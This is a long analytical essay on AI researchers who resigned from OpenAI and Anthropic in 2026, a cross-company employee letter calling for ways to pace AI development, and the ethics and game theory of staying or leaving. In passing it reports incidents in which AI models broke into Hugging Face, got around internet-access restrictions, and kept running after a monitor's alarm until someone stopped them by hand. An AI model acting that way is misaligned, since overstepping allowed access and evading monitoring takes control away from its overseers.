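Whistleblowing laws protect researchers who warn about a danger while staying in their jobs. A researcher who no longer wants to stay can resign and say why, as five people did publicly in 2026. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and David Robinson from OpenAI in October. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon, explained his reasons in a letter dated 26 November and updated on 1 December.

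Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling AI more intelligent than people, had set a precedent by leaving in May 2024. Sutskever did not criticise the company, but Leike did (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

The five people who left in 2026 objected to different things. Hitzig objected to a product, Sharma and Robinson to the culture of their companies, Zarkesh to a strategy, and Coxon to the race to build AI that can improve itself. A company can withdraw a product in a day and might change its culture in a few years, but it can't end the race by itself.

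### Advertising in ChatGPT

Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay on 11 February, as the company was introducing advertisements to ChatGPT. She described what users have confided to the chatbot as an "archive of human candor" (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and not to let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected these promises to weaken once the company depended on the revenue, and compared OpenAI's course to Facebook's.

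Her objection is the narrowest of the five. OpenAI could address it by dropping the advertisements, or perhaps by letting someone outside the company enforce the promises. A person could agree with her and still think OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities well. But her distrust applies to safety frameworks too, since management can drop them as easily as Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

### Sharma's missing examples

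Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, published his resignation letter and later reprinted it with a short introduction. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he thanked his colleagues and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there. He thought the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He criticised the company in only part of one sentence, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organisation where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

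Sharma gave no example in his letter. Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* called it "painfully devoid of specifics", and other journalists supplied details of their own. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) describes the pressures as ones on the safety team and includes bioterrorism among his concerns. But Sharma was writing about the whole organisation, and he listed defences against bioterrorism among the work he was proud of.

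In a footnote, Sharma named two internal documents in which he had discussed the pressures in more detail, one of them about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wrote that he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented him. He could therefore criticise Anthropic without being able to support the criticism, the same problem that Beth Barnes had pointed out at OpenAI. Nobody outside the company can judge whether he saw a serious failure or the ordinary compromises of a busy workplace.

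### Robinson on culture

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained why he left in The Atlantic essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, and admitted that such essays had become "something of a cliché".

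Robinson wrote that OpenAI's staff have succeeded through extreme confidence, so their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes this passage and his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". This optimism leads to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards. Robinson thinks this method guarantees periodic failures, and that they grow as the systems become more powerful, until one may be too large to learn from.

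He drew his evidence from the summer's incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company strengthened its controls, but another model then got around its restrictions on internet access. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, which paraphrases the essay at length, adds that the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and that two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the training run by hand.

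That detail helps explain why Robinson, as quoted by Business Today, thinks people should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws". A rule could have required OpenAI to monitor its training runs, but OpenAI was already doing so. It lacked a habit of assuming that the monitoring would fail or that nobody would answer the alarm. Robinson's criticism has some credibility because he wrote many of the company's rules himself.

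He proposed that AI companies rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. Current tests cannot guarantee that a model will choose safely when nobody is watching, so he also proposed that researchers develop a science that can show whether it will, before companies build much more capable systems.

OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had paused some training after the incidents. But Robinson was criticising the method of stopping after a failure, repairing the safeguards and starting again.

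### Nuclear plants and airports

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Robinson wants laboratories to work more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports". These have several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He could not recall meeting a colleague at OpenAI who had practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. A laboratory could hire people with this experience fairly cheaply.

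The comparison gives less support to his claim about rules. Nuclear plants and airlines have careful cultures partly because the law lets regulators close a careless plant or ground a careless airline. American nuclear operators did set up an institute to evaluate one another's plants, but they did so after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, under the threat of stricter regulation. Robinson himself concluded, according to Wallstreetcn, that the push for safety has to come from outside the companies. If so, laws are one of the few ways to provide it, and his argument works better as a warning that rules are not enough than as a reason to look elsewhere.

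Aviation also became safe through trial and error. Investigators reconstructed each crash, and airlines and manufacturers changed their designs and training in response. A laboratory that must avoid even one catastrophic failure can copy the layers of protection, but it can't learn where to put them from decades of accidents, as engineers did. Reactor designers also know the physics of what they are containing, whereas nobody can yet calculate how a new model will behave. Robinson's second proposal is meant to address that problem, and it is much harder to carry out than the first.

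### Zarkesh on Anthropic's strategy

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he says that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that this is part of the problem. He does not accuse his former colleagues of insincerity or breaking rules.

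Zarkesh argues that people who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, because they believe falling behind would let somebody worse shape the future. He describes a company that first doubted whether to work on more capable models at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally considered it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He also mentions the withdrawn commitment to pause.

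The strategy depends on distrusting competitors, so Anthropic has an incentive to keep distrusting them. The more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds. Zarkesh thinks individuals feel this incentive too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to suspect that their work does harm. He recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left.

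Zarkesh fears that this will spoil joint attempts to slow the industry down. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which laboratories normally guard closely. He saw the publication as an act of good faith that the companies could use as the basis for a shared limit. He conceded that OpenAI might favour this measure because it suits OpenAI, and that it is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But he worries that every possible measure will face reasonable objections like these, and that Anthropic won't be able to tell its reasonable objections from its competitive interests.

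A belief can be true even when the people who hold it have an incentive to believe it. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's directors later testified that they doubted whether they could trust its chief executive. Zarkesh had an incentive too, because his conviction grew during three months of conversations with people outside Anthropic, when he had already given up his job and had good reason to hope that he'd been right to. Anthropic also seems willing to fall behind sometimes, since Zarkesh himself credits it with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

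### Coxon on the race

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, in Coxon's view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

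He exposed no hidden breach, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Like Zarkesh, he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

So he accused Anthropic of irresponsibility without accusing it of breaking its own rules. A lab can follow its own rules and still be irresponsible if the race itself is reckless. Like Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, he objected to the plan as a whole, so if he had used Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its safety framework, there would have been nothing to investigate.

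The theory Coxon attributed to Anthropic also cannot be true of every laboratory, because they can't all be the most careful. Yet staff at several of them could sincerely believe it of their own laboratory and speed up for that reason. One resignation cannot correct this, nor can one company's change of policy unless the others follow. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, which is what people are supposed to do about the danger.

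### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this above 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

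Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar posts. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI, and that many of her peers agreed.

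These colleagues did not all endorse everything Coxon had said. Hubinger was replying to the post in which Coxon described what AI developers believe, and his remark that Anthropic was trying its best is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. Wang was replying to the post that made the charge, but she went on to describe the lack of a plan. It would be wrong to count either as a witness to misconduct.

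Machine learning researchers already had this fear in 2022, when the typical respondent to a survey that Nolan cites gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. But people in charge of safety research were now expressing it publicly while still working for the company, which made it difficult to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

Anthropic responded that it built "models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and that companies needed a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* found this unconvincing, partly because Anthropic had reportedly refused to give Britain's AI Security Institute one of its latest models to test before release. The reply is also compatible with everything Hubinger said, since Anthropic's safeguards could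 be the best in the industry and still be inadequate for superintelligence.

### How much difference a resignation makes

People who think of resigning over a danger often hear that somebody else will simply take the job. This is the replaceability argument. It does not prove that leaving is pointless, because a resignation can do more than remove one pair of hands. One can write its effect as a sum:

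effect of leaving = (replacement's work − your work) + public statement − influence you give up

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. They measure benefits to public safety in points, so work that makes AI more dangerous has a negative value. A safety researcher's work is worth 10 points, and her replacement's is worth 8 because the replacement is slightly less able. A capabilities researcher, who makes models more powerful, does 10 points of harm, and his replacement does 9. A public statement is worth 3 points. Influence is the chance that, by staying, the researcher would change one major decision worth 400 points.

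| Who leaves | Difference in work | Statement | Influence given up | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, 1% chance of changing the decision | −2 | +3 | −4 | −3 |
| Safety researcher, 0.1% chance | −2 | +3 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Capabilities researcher, 1% chance | +1 | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| Capabilities researcher, 0.1% chance | +1 | +3 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Capabilities researcher with no available replacement, 0.1% chance | +10 | +3 | −0.4 | +12.6 |

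When a replacement is available, the result depends on the estimate of the safety researcher's influence. Her leaving does harm if she has a 1% chance of changing the decision, and some good if she has a 0.1% chance. The harm and good balance at 0.25%, and nobody can estimate the odds of winning a future argument with a chief executive that precisely. The odds are not zero, since William Saunders and his colleagues once got OpenAI to promise not to release its most dangerous models. But a researcher can easily settle on 1% because she wants to stay, or on 0.1% because she is exhausted.

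The last row covers the case where the replaceability argument is false. Laboratories pay engineers very large sums, which suggests that good ones are scarce. A post may stay empty for months, and a new hire needs time to learn the job. If engineers are hard to replace, the case for leaving a job that makes AI more dangerous is stronger, and the case for leaving one that makes it safer is weaker.

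The value of a statement is hard to predict too. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views, according to Axios, but most resignations attract little notice, and readers may tire of them. The calculation also compares leaving with staying silent, but Hubinger stayed and spoke. When Zeteo collected the posts, his had 40.2 million views and the post he was answering had 24.1 million. He might have reached very few people if Coxon had not resigned first. Still, someone who can speak as freely inside the company as outside it gains much less by leaving.

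Leaving can make a speaker more credible. Zeteo asked whether Thomas would give up his equity once Anthropic's shares were on the market. Coxon had already given up his by resigning two months before any of it vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in the industry.

### Taking part in a wrong

Adding up effects in this way leaves out a reason many people would give for resigning, which is that they do not want to take part. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz defended this reason in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been about as deadly without any particular one of them. If each is accountable only for the difference he made, nobody is accountable for the destruction of the city.

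Kutz concluded that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own contribution changed nothing. Dennis Thompson had already rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done it. Kutz added that participants are accountable because they share a participatory intention, meaning that each intends to do their part in something the group is doing together.

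Robinson's safety reports were part of 12 launches. If one of those launches was a serious wrong, Kutz's principle would make him accountable for his part in it, even if another writer would have produced the same report. But it would not follow that he had to resign. An accountable person might instead owe an apology, help with repairs, or an effort to change what the group does next.

It is also harder to apply to safety staff than to bomber crews. An airman knew that the raid was meant to burn the city. Hubinger aims to prevent the disaster he thinks the industry may cause, and he may not intend to take any part in racing. But he knows that safety research helps a laboratory release and sell its models. Coxon's position was simpler because pretraining directly made the models more capable.

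In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning was far too quick, because it treats George's deepest commitments as one more item to weigh against other people's plans.

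The usual objection is that George protects his integrity at other people's expense, since the weapons will arrive sooner without him. This objection is serious when one person's presence makes a large difference. If Hubinger could noticeably lower the risk of extinction, it would be hard to tell everyone else that his integrity mattered more. The objection is much weaker if George is easily replaceable. Whether a replaceable person stays or leaves has little effect on the outcome, so the consequences give almost no reason to do either, and it is reasonable to leave because one does not want to take part.

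### Whether to work at a frontier laboratory

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written for years about the risk of AI seeking power, made the strongest case for working inside a laboratory. He left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help shape the character of its Claude models, and published his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. His case is strong because he concedes so much. He thought that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that no company had an adequate plan. He did not think any private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

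He joined because he thought this job might be the best way for him to help. Whether Anthropic does more good than harm is a separate question from whether one person does by working there. If the company is going to train Claude anyway, somebody will decide what values to aim for, and it matters whether that person has thought carefully about it. He also recognised that working there could limit what he could say and distort his judgement, as Zarkesh came to believe it had distorted his own.

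Remmelt Ellen had argued the opposite in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024). He gave four reasons:

- Researchers cannot invent safety methods fast enough to keep up with the growing complexity of the models and their connections to the outside world.
- Methods for inspecting and aligning models also make them easier to sell, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
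- Companies under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work, and the staff must then obey or lose their jobs.
- A respectable safety team helps a laboratory to recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

Carlsmith's argument partly answers the first of these, because a somewhat better set of values for a model may still be worth having even if nobody can fully solve the problem in time. It does not answer the last, because someone with Carlsmith's reputation makes Anthropic look more trustworthy as soon as he joins, whatever he achieves afterwards. The calculation for resignations omits this benefit to the company, though a researcher who leaves publicly reduces it.

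A commenter on Ellen's post argued from replaceability that refusing a safety job leaves it to someone with less skill and less concern. The commenter thought taking capabilities jobs could even be good, because managers can easily discount a warning from the safety team but not one from a worried engineer. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, also disagreed and continued to list jobs at the laboratories. Ellen answered that considering each decision separately was a mistake, because if a whole community stopped recommending these jobs, it would tell everyone that the work was harmful and make it harder for the laboratories to replace people.

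That is a good answer if enough people would join. A boycott by a few careful researchers would leave the laboratories with less careful researchers and little reason to change. Ellen says he would prefer that outcome because the danger would at least be more visible. That is a large gamble if the technology is as dangerous as he thinks.

The case for working inside is therefore much stronger for some jobs than for others. It is strong for a role that affects how a model behaves and that few outsiders could influence. Coxon's old job fits the case poorly, because good intentions do not make a more capable model safer, and he would have had to rely on influence he might never get to use. Robinson's departure is a greater loss. The public learned about OpenAI's models from the reports he wrote, and his successor may be less willing to include bad news.

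### What changed, and who was left

The two departures in February had no obvious effect on either company's policy. Later that month Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the opposite of what one would expect if Sharma's letter had persuaded management. Coxon's resignation had the clearest political effect. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. However, Sanders had only promised a bill, and he already wanted stricter rules.

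Several laboratories called for a slower pace soon afterwards, but it would be rash to credit Coxon, because more than 1,300 employees had already asked in July for ways to slow down, and the companies had started pausing some of their work after the summer's break-ins. He may have made the calls more urgent. Zarkesh's letter is too recent to have had much effect, and he wrote it for a narrower audience, his former colleagues, who are best placed to act on it.

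Hirschman worried that the members who care most would leave first. There is some evidence of this at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) names eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left in the months around Sutskever's and Leike's departures. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of the company's longest-serving employees. Rapid hiring explains much of that, but such short tenures still mean that few people there remember what earlier staff objected to or what management promised them.

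Anthropic seems to have lost fewer of its critics. Zarkesh says that few people leave, and the senior staff who replied to Coxon showed no sign of planning to follow him. Zarkesh's explanation is that he thinks intelligent people who share the same biases find them very hard to see. If he is right, Anthropic could keep nearly all its worried researchers and still hear little disagreement about its strategy.

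Departing researchers do not always lose their influence on the industry. Leike joined Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI, several of them over safety. They created a more cautious competitor, but Zarkesh now blames it for accelerating the race, both by advancing the technology and by giving Chinese developers better models to imitate. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Wallstreetcn reports. He now helps decide whether OpenAI may release a model, a power he never had as an employee.

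## Staff pressure across companies in 2026

The researchers who resigned in 2026 acted one at a time. That July, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies signed a joint request to the American government without leaving their jobs. By October, some researchers were also claiming credit for changes in what their employers lobbied for, though the evidence for those claims is uneven.

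### The Pacing the Frontier letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this work deliberately.

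In 2026, employees at the biggest AI companies signed an open letter asking for the means to slow down later. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they had asked for a slowdown, but the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, read the wording more closely and pointed out that they were not asking for one yet. People could therefore sign even if they thought a slowdown premature or disagreed about how bad the danger was.

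More than 1,000 people signed the letter on the first day, and Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) gives a total of 1,386. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines among the signatories' employers. Nobody seems to have published a count by company. Google, Meta and Microsoft together employ hundreds of thousands of people, so the signatories were a tiny share of all staff, though probably a much larger share of those who build frontier models.

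Many of the letter's signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic publicly supported the letter the same day. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Meta declined to comment, and Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

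Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, so the petition was hardly a staff revolt. An Anthropic engineer risked little by signing after her chief executive had, and in Granovetter's terms, his signature must have lowered many employees' thresholds for signing. Signing may have taken more courage at Google or Meta.

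The signatories fulfilled the duty Stephanie Collins describes, to signal willingness to coordinate, and did so across companies that compete fiercely for customers and staff. But none of them promised to refuse any work, and a signal that requires almost no sacrifice is weak evidence of what the sender would give up later.

### Why the signatories turned to government

The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI added in a comment that it is in each company's interest "to push the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off with a slower arrival.

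The table uses two companies and invented payoffs to illustrate the problem. The first number in each cell is company A's gain and the second is company B's, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down too. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by slowing down. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and B reasons the same way. They both continue and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

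A government can change these payoffs by imposing a 2-point fine on any company that continues. A then gets 2 instead of 4 for continuing when B slows down, and −1 instead of 1 when B also continues. Slowing down is now better in both cases, so neither company has to trust the other.

Some companies may not have these preferences. Suppose A's leaders think that uncontrolled AI would ruin them along with everyone else, so that winning the race alone is worth 2 to them rather than 4. They would then prefer to slow down if B slowed down, since 3 is more than 2, but would still continue if B continued. If *p* is the probability that B slows down, A expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from continuing. Slowing down is better when *p* is above one half.

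With those preferences, a letter can help even without a fine, because it gives each company a reason to raise its estimate of *p*. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In the original table, common knowledge doesn't help and only enforcement works. Executives who say they would gladly slow down if others did are claiming to have the preferences under which a letter can help, which is difficult to check.

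The real race also has more than two competitors. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). An American law would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not their Chinese competitors, which Amodei estimates are at most six to twelve months behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, America's lead is far too short for that, and the international part of the signatories' request matters most.

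### Where researchers' power comes from

Until a government acts, researchers can influence the race only through their employers. Curi reports that the best researchers are extraordinarily scarce. In 2025, competition for staff pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the most sought-after researchers also won favourable vesting schedules. A company that loses one of them to a competitor has to find a replacement, while the competitor gains the researcher's experience.

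Researchers can also reach the public directly. The laboratories mostly let them post freely on X, including criticism of rivals, and Evan Hubinger's post agreeing with Jacob Coxon had tens of millions of views. A manager who disciplined someone with that audience would probably draw more attention to the criticism.

Laboratories also worry about people they have not hired yet. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks companies fear their staff will conclude that they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and attract talent. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation for this reason. Amodei has tried to use this fear. He asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested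 in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

Amodei is describing his own company's good influence, and no competitor has confirmed his account. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and worries that candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead the companies they reject.

If the mechanism works, though, it could change the payoffs in the original table. Suppose that cautious researchers move to whichever company slows down, and that this adds *t* points to its payoff and subtracts *t* from the other's. When both companies do the same thing, nobody moves. If B continues, A now gets *t* by slowing down and 1 by continuing. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 − *t* by continuing. Slowing down is better in both cases once *t* is greater than 1, so researchers could have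 the same effect as a fine without Congress having to act.

Researchers would have to agree on which company was more careful, and enough of them would have to move. Someone who thinks, as Coxon does, that OpenAI and Anthropic are both behaving irresponsibly has no reason to move between them. Researchers also may not stay scarce. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. If AI takes over much of AI research, as the signatories expect, researchers will be easiest to replace when they most want to slow their employers down.

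### Who has little of it

Curi calls the influential researchers "a small cadre", and journalists have written much less about everyone else. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, and a laboratory can drop one by letting the contract expire. A junior engineer competes with many applicants and may have years of unvested equity. Someone whose visa depends on the employer has even more to lose.

Employees who are foreign nationals signed letters in 2026. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentioned being a foreign national in a public comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. But Anthropic had endorsed that letter, and opposing an employer would be harder.

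This unevenness affects individuals' duties. It would be unreasonable to expect a contractor to be as defiant as a researcher whom three companies want to hire. The researcher risks little by objecting, so she has a stronger duty to do so. She should also ask less secure colleagues what they have noticed, because otherwise executives will hear mainly about what worries their highest-paid scientists.

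### Brockman's cancelled donation

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and pledged another $25 million for 2026. Some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with the scale of the couple's political donations, which also included $25 million to a group supporting President Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, a summary of a February WIRED report. In September Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more. He wrote that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

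Brockman's message to employees is the best evidence of staff influence in any of the four cases, because he made the decision and gave that influence as a reason. The New York Times obtained the message, and Common Dreams' *Stand With the People* quotes it. Still, he had an incentive to tell employees that they had been heard. His complaint that the group reflected on the company suggests that he was also concerned about the company's public reputation. Since the start of the year, a campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over his donations. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, credited the decision to progressives' efforts to make the group toxic.

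Brockman may also have been disappointed with Leading the Future's results. Fortune (2026) reports that the group spent $8 million in a New York primary in June to oppose Alex Bores, who wanted stricter rules for AI. Bores lost, but the winner promised to pursue the same regulation. However, a New York Times analysis found that candidates backed by the main AI groups almost always won, which weakens this explanation.

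Staff discontent probably contributed, as did the public criticism that helped cause it. OpenAI describes the donations as personal, so employees had no formal say in them and could only make them embarrassing. They did not get the first $25 million back. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in late October that the group was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races.

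### OpenAI's support for state bills

OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois in 2026 and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. This is their own account of their influence, and nobody has published a message or meeting record that supports it.

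OpenAI disagrees. A spokesperson said the company has plenty of internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". Other people close to the companies gave Curi a more cynical explanation. They said executives expected some regulation anyway after the summer's incidents and the political backlash, and wanted to shape it.

Staff could have had considerable influence even if OpenAI's explanation is true. Executives learn what the technology is doing largely from the researchers who test it, and a researcher who reports that a model has escaped its environment may change the company's policy without mentioning any bill. The available evidence is not enough to distinguish this kind of influence from lobbying by staff, because the incidents gave everyone a reason to change position at about the same time.

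Anthropic's staff had less opportunity to influence their company's lobbying. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the commerce secretary could ask for a halt to training. The secretary would have to convince a particular court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin complains that the secrecy made it very hard for anyone inside or outside the company to object.

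After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrode state laws, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Wiblin is campaigning against the draft, though he accepts that Anthropic has good reason not to give a hostile administration broad powers over the company. He urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure. They could have applied pressure earlier, and perhaps more effectively, if the company had shown them the draft.

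### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Four days after Coxon resigned and Hubinger replied to him, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow improvements to their models' capabilities. He added that this did not mean "halting model training or technical progress", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Hubinger supported him the same day, writing that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

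*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that Altman also agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "HOAX", according to Wright's *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (2026).

Anthropic and its chief executive, Amodei, already held this view before he spoke, although the order of events could suggest that staff forced him to. In June, before the joint letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Amodei signed the letter in July. The same month, Altman said that companies might have to pace development, after a security breach that he described as the first he had felt "viscerally". Employees may have affected when the executives spoke and how bluntly, but there's little sign that they changed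 anyone's mind.

Some critics see a commercial motive. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later legislative plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small developers cannot. That motive could explain why a large company would ask for new laws, but it explains less well why Anthropic also delayed its own next model that autumn.

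### The training pauses

OpenAI's two pauses each followed a specific failure, and nobody has produced evidence that employees demanded either one. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own training. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to hold models back until there was independent oversight, but they asked at the end of October, too late to have caused either pause.

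Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the delay. If so, that rules out the usual alternative explanation and makes it more plausible that worried employees had some effect. But nobody has described employees asking for the delay, and it could also reflect Amodei's public commitment in September to a slower pace.

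He announced the delay on 30 November, six days after a widely read report on dissent at the company. The report can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its 26 October filing for its stock market listing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches that points out this earlier disclosure, argues that there was a real delay, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but notes that nobody outside the company can check the dates.

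Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* adds that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, which gave the company another reason to look careful, though the delay could still have been sincere.

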